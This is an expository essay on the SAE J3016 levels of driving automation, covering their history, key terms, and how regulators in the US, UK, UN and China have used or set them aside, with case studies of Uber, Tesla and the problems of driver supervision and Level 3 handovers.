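SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive anywhere a person reasonably could. J3016's exact wording matters because laws cite it and a committee revises it in dated editions, neither of which is true of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

### From a German legal question to an SAE standard

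The SAE levels grew out of work at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, where Tom Gasser and colleagues studied the legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation. German law at the time required drivers to pay attention throughout a trip. Drivers could legally use a system that helped them while they paid attention, but they would break the law if they relied on it to watch the road for them. BASt defined five categories: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. The driver's duty to keep watching became a problem at the step from partial to high automation.

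The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own five levels in May 2013, numbered 0 to 4. BASt and NHTSA used "full" differently. Under BASt's definition, a system that worked only on motorways could count as fully automated, as long as it could bring the car to a safe stop if the driver failed to take over at the exit. NHTSA's "full self-driving automation" meant that the vehicle could handle an entire trip.

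SAE International issued the first J3016 in January 2014 as an "information report", according to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that the J3016 committee largely adopted BASt's categories. The committee added a sixth level for systems that can drive in all conditions and defined supporting terms. It also changed the names to fit, so BASt's "full" automation became SAE's "high" automation.

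The committee drew its main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first edition, the driver monitors the driving environment up to Level 2, and the system monitors it from Level 3 up. BASt had needed this boundary to work out when a driver would be breaking German law, and the committee made it central to an international engineering vocabulary.

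NHTSA dropped its levels in September 2016, when the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. By December 2018, Heavy Duty Trucking was calling J3016 the de facto global standard. The switch was probably easy, because NHTSA's levels were only three years old and came from a policy statement, not a regulation. Without the switch, "Level 4" would have had two meanings in the United States, since NHTSA's Level 4 covered both Level 4 and Level 5 in SAE's scheme.

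### Later editions

According to SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the second edition kept the original level names, numbers and functional distinctions, but Inagaki finds a decisive change in the definition of Level 4. In 2014, a Level 4 system had to cope even if a driver did not respond properly to a request to take over. The 2016 wording removed the expectation that anyone would respond, which suits a vehicle with no driver on board.

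SAE and ISO revised the text jointly in 2021, with representatives from nine countries, according to SAE International. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that earlier versions contained a fair amount of North American jargon because Americans had written most of them. One of the hardest questions was how to classify remote help. For example, a driverless car might stop behind a double-parked van that it cannot pass without crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in a control room steers the car round the van with a joystick, that person is driving remotely and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person instead sends an instruction and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the vehicle is Level 4.

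The newest edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which a reseller's listing dates to 20 September 2026. The committee has replaced the short names of the levels with descriptions. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. ISO has marked its counterpart to SAE's 2021 text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

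### The driving terms

J3016 divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational work. Deciding to visit a friend and choosing the route are strategic. Deciding to overtake a lorry is tactical, and the small steering corrections that keep the car in its lane are operational. The dynamic driving task covers only the tactical and operational work. It includes steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres, signalling, and watching for and responding to objects and events.

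The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer designed a feature. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is the response when a system fails in a way that affects its driving, or when it leaves its operational design domain. If a person is responsible for fallback, they can drive on. For instance, a motorway system may ask the driver to take over at a crash scene, and the driver steers past the wreckage. If the system is responsible, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. It might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the hard shoulder and call for help. But stopping in the lane can also qualify, so a car in a minimal risk condition has not necessarily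 stopped somewhere safe.

### Five questions

In *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a presentation of work by six carmakers, Tellis shows that five yes-or-no questions are enough to assign a level. The questions come in order, and the first answer that matches the middle column determines the level.

| Question about the feature | Answer | Level and 2021 name |
|---|---|---|
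| Does it control steering or speed on a sustained basis? | No | 0, no driving automation |
| Does it control both at once? | No | 1, driver assistance |
| Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? | Yes | 2, partial driving automation |
| Does it rely on a person for fallback? | Yes | 3, conditional driving automation |
| Does it work only in certain conditions? | Yes | 4, high driving automation |
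| | No | 5, full driving automation |

The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which can save a life but intervenes only for a moment. A car with only this feature is therefore at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control slows down for the car in front, so it reaches Level 1.

A Level 4 feature must always be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without a person's help. A feature that can pull onto the hard shoulder by itself most of the time, but needs a person on a bridge that has no shoulder, is still Level 3. Level 5 allows some limits. The system can stop and wait in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible driver would, and its maker can confine it to one country for legal or business reasons.

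### One trip at four levels

In an example from the 2021 edition, a single car has features at Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a woman drives this car to a shopping centre. On the way to the motorway she sets the adaptive cruise control, which keeps her distance from the car in front while she steers (Level 1). On the motorway she switches on a driving assistant that also steers, but she still has to watch the road and correct its mistakes (Level 2).

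The traffic thickens and she turns on a traffic-jam feature (Level 3). Under J3016, she can now stop watching the road, but she has to stay in the driver's seat and be ready to respond. When the jam clears, the car leaves the feature's operational design domain and prompts her to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds while she does. She then drives off the motorway herself, at Level 0. At the shopping centre she gets out and the car parks itself in a nearby garage (Level 4). If something fails on the way, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without her.

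All four features might use much of the same hardware and software. The woman's responsibilities change during the trip because she engages different features, and the car has no single level. The label "a Level 4 car" would be accurate only for a few minutes of slow driving in a garage and could mislead her about what the car does at motorway speed. SAE recommends naming the system and saying whether it is only fitted or also in use. A car with the traffic-jam feature is "Level 3 ADS-equipped" (ADS stands for automated driving system), and it becomes "Level 3 ADS-operated" when someone switches the feature on.

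Even a single feature can be too small a unit to classify. Tellis applies the levels to all the functions a driver can use at the same time. If a driver switches on adaptive cruise control and a separate lane-centring feature, the car controls both speed and steering. Each feature is Level 1 by itself, but together they do what a Level 2 feature does.

### Assigned, not measured

SAE International calls J3016 a convention and states that it imposes no requirements. A company that sells a Level 3 feature as Level 4 mislabels it, but J3016 alone is not a basis for calling the feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe". The 2026 edition adds that J3016 is not a safety standard.

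The manufacturer determines the level, which expresses what it designed the feature to do. Three of SAE's examples show how far this principle goes:

- A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle.
- A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still its "fallback-ready user".
- A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary.

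SAE's reason is that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. An engineer might ride in a car for a week without needing to touch the wheel and still not know whether the feature was an excellent Level 2 or an ordinary Level 3. By calling a feature Level 3, the manufacturer tells people that nobody needs to watch the road and that a request to take over will come in time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, similarly describes a feature's level and operational design domain as a promise from its developer to the public.

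SAE defined its levels by design intent, a defensible choice for a vocabulary whose first stated purpose is to clarify the driver's role. Levels based on performance, such as the number of hazards a system misses per million kilometres, would have taught the driver less about her job. She could not infer from a low rate of missed hazards whether the manufacturer expects her to catch the rest. Performance levels would also have required agreed tests for every kind of road and weather, and a car might have changed level with each software update.

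This choice relies on manufacturers to classify their own products, which is its weakness. Wendling expected liability and competitors to deter a company from selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3. Those pressures work best against companies that claim too high a level. A company that rates a capable system too low has warned its customers to keep watching the road, so they have less ground for complaint.

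### Why Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2

SAE describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and do not rank features by merit, technical sophistication or order of release. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have met the Level 4 definition for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer.

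This happens because J3016 uses one scale for both how much of the driving the system does and how varied the conditions are. SAE International acknowledges this and says that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must include its operational design domain as well as its level. "Level 4" alone could refer to a parking feature or a taxi service covering a city centre.

But the numbers do have an order, because the system takes over more of the work at each step from Level 1 to Level 4. The committee itself lists a "step-wise progression" among its improvements on BASt's categories. Names such as "partial", "high" and "full" reinforce the impression of a ranking. Readers can correctly infer that Level 4 is more automated than Level 2, but they may wrongly assume that it must also be safer or more advanced. The committee could have made that mistake less likely by using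 letters or plain descriptions, and the new wording of 2026 is a late step in that direction.

SAE also prohibits fractional levels. Suppliers had begun to advertise "Level 2-Plus" for their more capable driver-support features, and Wendling replied that "There are no in-betweens!" Her objection makes sense for the driver's responsibilities. A person can't be half responsible for noticing a child in the road, and a driver who doesn't know when the system will make a mistake has to watch it all the time. But engineers comparing two Level 2 features need some other measure of quality, and J3016 doesn't provide one.

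### A vocabulary for lawmakers

These limits are somewhat at odds with another of SAE's aims, helping to answer questions of scope in laws and regulations. SAE calls the levels technical rather than legal, and notes that "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. But a law that uses the levels also relies on design intent, because the levels do.

Like J3016, medical-device law in the United States and the European Union bases its scope on what the manufacturer intends a product to do. Regulators can look for that intention in labels and advertising, and for many devices they separately require evidence that the device works. J3016 contains no procedure for either task, so lawmakers who use its levels have to decide what counts as proof of design intent and how well a feature must perform. If they don't, most of the fault is theirs, because SAE has stated plainly what its levels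 cannot do.

### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

J3016 advises against using the term "autonomous vehicle". Robotics and AI researchers long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. According to SAE International, people gradually broadened the word's meaning until it was much the same as "automated". The broader usage obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside help. A car that needs data from other vehicles for an important function is better described as "cooperative".

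People also disagree about which cars "autonomous" covers. Some reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have defined it to mean roughly Level 3 and above. SAE discourages "self-driving" for similar reasons. It also finds "automated vehicle" unsatisfactory, because the phrase doesn't distinguish a car that a person can also drive from one that only a system can drive.

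SAE's remaining objection comes from law, where autonomy means self-government. Even the most advanced driving systems, it argues, follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. The passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, still chooses where to go, and SAE's definition of the dynamic driving task leaves out this choice. Software may choose destinations for a delivery fleet, but SAE still treats the purposes behind those choices as the user's. The levels therefore measure how much of the driving a system does and have no category for a system with its own goals.

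ISO has not followed the same policy in all its standards. In 2021, the year it published the joint driving vocabulary, it kept "a degree of autonomy" in its definition of a robot.

SAE has not always followed its own advice. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy", and the introduction to Wendling's 2021 interview on SAE's website referred to the "autonomous-vehicle (AV) engineering community".

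## What have the SAE terms done for safety regulation?

The best evidence that J3016 has helped safety comes from crash reports. In June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to the agency. The order covers vehicles with an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) and, under separate rules, vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance. Until then, the agency had relied heavily on news stories, customer complaints and information that companies volunteered.

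### The American crash-reporting order

A crash counts if the feature was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed back control one second before the collision.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. For a Level 2 car, that means a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag went off. A Level 2 crash no longer counts just because a vehicle needed towing, but a crash involving an automated driving system still does. For these systems, companies also file monthly reports of lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage.

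NHTSA has acted on these reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports under the order, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature after finding four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Neither company would have had to send NHTSA those reports without the order.

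In roughly the first ten months of data, companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 features, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems. A combined total of 522 would have been nearly useless because investigators examine different things in the two kinds of crash. They want to know whether a Level 2 driver was watching the road and whether the car made it too easy to stop watching, while in a driverless crash they have only the system and its operator to examine.

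These counts can't show which kind of system is safer, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive with the feature on. If one manufacturer reports 100 crashes over a billion miles and another reports 10 over 20 million, the second has five times the crash rate despite reporting fewer crashes. The reporting thresholds also differ, so a crash that badly dents a bumper can be reportable for a driverless taxi but not for a Level 2 car. Carmakers whose vehicles automatically transmit data also learn of crashes that their competitors hear about only if a customer complains, which probably inflates Tesla's share of reported crashes.

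Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, so outsiders can work out a crash rate for its cars. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to disclose mileage, but the agency could add that requirement for all of them without changing the definitions in J3016.

### Rules with and without the numbers

Other regulators have drawn the same boundary without using SAE's numbers. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first binding international regulation for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away. It describes one function, automated lane keeping, in which the driver switches on a system that controls steering and speed for long periods without further input. At first, the regulation allowed this only at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. If the system asks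 the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. In 2022, delegates raised the speed limit to 130 kilometres per hour without having to decide whether the faster system belonged at a different level.

The same UN body, the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), did use the levels in Regulation 171, on driver assistance. In its introduction to those rules, UNECE (2024) treats the systems as SAE Level 2 and contrasts them with Levels 3 to 5. A manufacturer can use the levels here to identify which set of rules to read.

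Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its own two-part test for self-driving. The manufacturer must intend the car to travel without anyone controlling it or watching the road in readiness to intervene, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally. J3016 includes only the first part, design intent, while the Act makes the legal category depend on performance as well.

The Act then separates features that need a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, from those that don't. This division is close to SAE's boundary between Levels 3 and 4. British engineers still use SAE's terms, and *Automated driving system (ADS)*, an entry in the vocabulary of the national standards body, BSI, adapts its definition from J3016.

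### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. It needed two because its members belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical requirements but also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

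Neither regulation has much legal force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice to governments (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives them six months to object to Regulation 185, which will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation has to go through each country's own lawmaking process. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the American law firm Sidley, says the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law.

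Both texts keep SAE's component terms. An automated driving system is hardware and software that can continuously perform "the entire Dynamic Driving Task", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to the rules by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Manufacturers must also describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other traffic.

The rules do not sort features by level. AUTOCRYPT describes two categories, ADSF-1 for features that need a fallback user who can take over on request and ADSF-2 for features that don't. Working papers from the UN drafting group use the same split. In one of them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE points out that an ADSF-2 vehicle may still have people in it, but the system cannot depend on them for fallback.

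If a police officer waves traffic off a motorway after a crash, a car with an ADSF-1 feature can hand control to its fallback user, who follows the officer's directions. A driverless taxi needs another way to comply, and a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggests remote intervention or letting the officer drive. This distinction between features with and without a fallback user is much the same as the one between SAE Levels 3 and 4. Level 5 has no separate category because a feature that can drive anywhere has a very wide operational design domain.

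### What a safety case has to show

The UN rules require manufacturers to support their claims about a feature with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

A manufacturer might claim that its driverless shuttle, designed for dry city streets in daylight at up to 40 kilometres per hour, will stop for a child who walks out from behind a parked van. It might argue that the shuttle can stop within about 12 metres and that its sensors will detect the child from farther away than that. For evidence, it could simulate thousands of variations of the scenario, repeat some of them on a track with a dummy, and compare both with records from public roads. It would also have to show that its simulator is realistic enough to trust.

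The operational design domain keeps this work manageable. The manufacturer doesn't need to prove that the shuttle can drive in snow, but it must show what happens if snow starts partway through a trip. The assessor can then choose tests to check the case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a European Commission paper proposes basing that choice on the feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. A shared definition of the domain therefore helps make tests comparable, because a good result in daylight is weak evidence about a system that another company intends to run at night.

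Manufacturers must also operate an audited safety management system, fit a data recorder and monitor their vehicles after launch. If a shuttle hits a child in a situation the safety case covered, the manufacturer has to investigate, report the crash and correct its analysis.

The weak point is the standard of proof. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules set few numerical limits. Sidley quotes one requirement from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would require each manufacturer to explain how it applies the human benchmark, and would accept several methods. Two companies could therefore judge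 their systems against quite different standards of competent and careful driving.

The drafters intended this flexibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the working group's Japanese co-chair told delegates that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, but engineers could tune a system to pass them, and no list of tests covers every street. A lot now depends on how well assessors can spot a bad argument. Regulation 185 isn't in force, so there is no record of their decisions to judge them by.

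The exact scope of even the component terms is still disputed. The drafting group has had to interpret what performing the driving task in "real time" means, and its November 2026 guidance allows a system to combine sensor readings with map data, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). SAE and ISO separated remote driving from remote assistance in 2021, but in October Britain was still asking the group to agree on categories of remote support, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

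Japan has raised a different problem with some new systems, which use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. These systems still fit the definition, because the dynamic driving task lists what must be done on the road and doesn't specify the software's design. But investigators may struggle to work out why the model made a fatal decision, so Japan wants the group to consider whether these systems need extra requirements.

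### China keeps the levels

China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems other than automated parking. The levels come from a 2021 Chinese taxonomy that broadly parallels J3016. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later.

The level affects what a manufacturer has to build. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from Europe's standards office in China, says that Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to make itself safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside, or at least in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside too dangerous. Level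 4 systems have a similar duty but no driver to ask first.

China is asking for more than SAE's Level 3 because that level relies on a person for fallback. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), an article on the February draft, says the requirements bring Chinese Level 3 systems closer to SAE's Level 4. A feature could therefore meet SAE's definition of Level 3 but be illegal to sell in China, so engineers would be wrong to assume that "Level 3" implies the same equipment everywhere.

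China's regulators also use more than the SAE level number. In December 2025, the ministry approved two Level 3 cars for public roads under different conditions. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), one could drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 kilometres per hour, in congestion on certain Chongqing expressways, and the other at up to 80 on designated Beijing highways. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* reports that a separate mandatory standard for driver assistance covers single-lane, multilane and navigation-assisted systems, so regulators evidently found "Level 2" alone too coarse.

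A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, defines automated-driving vehicles without referring to levels. As *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises it, such a vehicle performs the entire dynamic driving task in place of the driver within its design operating conditions. If the system breaks a traffic rule while it is driving, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation.

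### Which terms lasted?

The evidence is mixed on whether SAE's component terms have outlasted its numbered levels. The UN's history is consistent with that view, since AUTOCRYPT says that the UN's 2019 framework was for Level 3 and above, whereas the 2026 rules use the two kinds of feature instead.

| Rules | Sorted by level? | Main dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (2020) | No | A single function, automated lane keeping |
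| NHTSA's order (2021) | Yes | Level 2, or an automated driving system |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024) | In its introduction | Driver assistance under constant supervision |
| British Act (2024) | No | User-in-charge needed, or not |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (2026) | No | Fallback user needed, or not |
| China's GB 44721 (2026) | Yes | Level 3 or Level 4 |

The SAE level numbers still work as legal categories in China and at NHTSA, but Britain's self-driving test uses neither the levels nor the phrase "dynamic driving task". Regulators have most consistently kept the distinctions based on what the person has to do. All six sets of rules depend on whether someone must watch the road, and the three most recent also depend on whether someone must be ready to take over. None has separate requirements for Level 5. Regulators have kept the levels where they match one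 of these distinctions, but lawmakers can make the same distinctions without using numbered levels.

### Could regulators have managed without J3016?

Individual countries probably could have regulated self-driving cars without the SAE terms. NHTSA's 2013 levels already separated cars that need constant supervision from those that don't, so the agency could have used them to write much the same crash-reporting order. Britain's lawyers produced a workable test in ordinary legal language. Regulators would surely have arrived at the idea of an operational design domain under some name, because nobody can approve a self-driving car without knowing where it is supposed to drive. The British Act uses the phrase "locations and circumstances" for this idea.

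International rules would have been harder to write without a common vocabulary. Delegates from Washington, Beijing and Brussels would have had to agree on what driving consists of before they could discuss how safely a machine should do it. Even with shared terms, they took about ten years. Separate definitions caused a minor problem in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set approval rules for "fully automated vehicles", and in 2026 the Commission had to change several definitions, partly to bring the rules into line with the UN's.

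J3016 therefore deserves credit mainly for coordination, for which Hart thought an arbitrary early choice was good enough. It may have saved years of negotiation, though no one can measure how many. No one yet knows whether the resulting UN rules prevent crashes.

The UN group depends less on SAE because it has written its own definitions. It is due to discuss the 2026 edition of J3016 in The Hague from 7 December, according to an agenda summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. If delegates prefer SAE's new wording, they will have to amend both regulations. The proposed timetable in GlobalAutoRegs allows until January 2029 for the final drafts.

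## Where have the SAE levels got in the way of safety?

Many American states regulate cars at SAE Levels 3 to 5 but not at Level 2, and manufacturers assign the levels themselves. A company can therefore try to avoid the rules by keeping a person in the driver's seat and saying that person is driving. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". He points out that a Level 4 test car with a safety driver looks much like a Level 2 car with an attentive owner. The difference is what the manufacturer intends, which an inspector can't see.

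### Uber's permit dispute

In December 2016, Uber launched a ride service in San Francisco with cars it promoted as self-driving. Twenty other companies had state permits to test such cars, but Uber had not applied for one. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*). Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, argued that its cars could not do that. Each had a driver and an engineer in the front seats to take over at construction zones and other difficult places. According to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016), he compared the cars to Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit.

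With a permit, Uber would have had to report every crash and every time a person took control, and the public could have read the reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) offered to approve an application in as little as three days, but Uber refused. A week after the launch, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them off California's roads, as Thanawala (2016) reported in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*.

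Witnesses saw Uber's cars fail to stop for red lights. Uber cited one of these incidents as evidence that the cars needed constant monitoring and therefore didn't need a permit. Under that interpretation, a prototype is exempt from the testing rules because it drives badly, and a company needs a testing permit only once its car no longer needs a test driver.

Uber's argument relied on California's wording, not SAE's. California defined autonomous cars by what they could already do, whereas the 2016 edition of SAE International's J3016 assigned roles by a system's design, whatever happened on the road. The 2021 edition calls it "incorrect" to class a test car designed for Level 4 as Level 2 simply because a test driver supervises it. Uber was trying to build cars that needed no driver, so J3016 would have put them at Level 4. California adopted SAE's levels in its 2018 testing rules.

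Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The test driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The definition of Level 2 did not cause Arizona's lack of rules.

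### Tesla's two descriptions

Classifying a system by its design intent works less well when the company describes that intent in two ways. In 2020, Tesla told the California DMV that the city-driving feature in its "Full Self-Driving" package was Level 2 and would remain so at final release. From May 2021, its marketing described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Such a system would be at least Level 4. J3016 has no procedure for choosing between the two statements, and California let Tesla's customers use the feature without testing permits.

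California's DMV challenged Tesla's advertising instead. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December, the DMV agreed that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and delayed the sales suspension for 60 days to let Tesla address its use of the name "Autopilot". Tesla replied that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

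Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Car owners have had less success in federal court, where an appeals court decertified a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that every class member had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

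These rulings all concern what Tesla told buyers. None decided whether the feature belongs at Level 2, so a company can correct its advertising and keep selling the same software under the same rules. Koopman warns that companies could take the argument further. For example, a firm could remove the steering wheel, have one remote supervisor watch ten cars at once, and still claim that its taxi service is Level 2.

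### Level 2 features outside their design conditions

Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features are designed to check their operating conditions and to work only within them. SAE International doesn't expect this of Level 2 features, so the driver has to decide where it is safe to use one.

The NTSB investigated three fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across its path. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for motorways without cross traffic, but the car let its driver use it on an ordinary divided highway. In 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Model 3 drove under a lorry crossing its path, again on a type of road the steering wasn't designed for.

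The third crash happened on a motorway in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot steered Walter Huang's Model X towards a concrete barrier while he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention.

The NTSB found that drivers had relied too much on the automation in all three cases, but it also criticised Tesla's design for letting them disengage from driving. In 2017, it recommended that six carmakers restrict their Level 2 features to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that they had. All but Tesla had replied by February 2020. NHTSA didn't develop the check, and the NTSB listed that failure among the factors that contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

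NHTSA eventually used its power over defects. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and could lock out drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Drivers could still use the steering feature on roads with cross traffic. Four months later, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part, and opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. UN Regulation 171 goes further by requiring driver-assistance systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

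Making automatic limits part of SAE's definition of Level 2 would probably have backfired. A feature that steered and braked on any road would then have had no level, and a law that applied to Level 2 would not have covered the cars that worried the NTSB. The NTSB's recommendations went to carmakers and NHTSA, who could have followed them without any change to J3016.

### Can anyone supervise a car that nearly always gets it right?

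*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that Level 2 is a case of "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and give people the rest. At Level 2, the driver is left to watch for rare mistakes, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't do this for long. The article adds that a designer may be legally liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between the accident and a precaution the designer didn't take. On this view, Huang's inattention was a foreseeable result of the design, so it doesn't excuse Tesla.

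Koopman gives the example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver soon learns to be ready to brake at every one. If the car instead stops correctly 999 times in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it drives through the thousandth sign. This matches the lumberjack effect described in earlier research on automation.

In a 2018 test-track study, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The automation didn't react, and 21 people crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. They apparently saw it but expected the car to deal with it. Cameras that only check where drivers look would not have detected the problem.

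J3016 isn't much to blame for this division of work, because Mercedes-Benz was already selling cars that steered and controlled their speed together in 2013, before SAE published the first edition of J3016. But the definition can fairly be criticized for treating supervision as something a driver simply does, when the evidence suggests that a car has to be designed to make supervision possible.

### The Level 3 handover

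At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but has to respond to a request to take over. In 2018, Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan examined what happens if the driver doesn't respond. They read the 2016 edition of J3016 as describing a system that switches itself off some time after its request, even if nobody has taken over. They compared that design with three others based on the original ten levels of automation, which Sheridan had co-written.

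| Request to the driver | Sheridan's level | If the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Take over within a set time | None (their reading of J3016) | The system switches off and nobody controls the car |
| Take over; the system will switch off once you have | 5 | The system keeps control and tries to make the car safe |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | 6 | Nobody controls the car, but after a refusal the system makes it safe |
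| Take over now; the system is switching off | 6.5 | The system switches off almost at once and nobody controls the car |

Their comparison uses expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by probability. Let *a* be the benefit if the driver takes over, *b* the benefit if the car makes itself safe, *c* the harm if nobody controls it, and *p* the probability that the driver doesn't respond. The plain request is worth (1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*. The level 5 request is worth (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, which is *p*(*b* + *c*) more. If 20 drivers in 1,000 fail to respond, the plain request leaves 20 cars out of control and the level 5 request leaves none, as long as the system still works. The level 6 design comes second, because some drivers who can't cope will refuse, and the level 6.5 design comes last.

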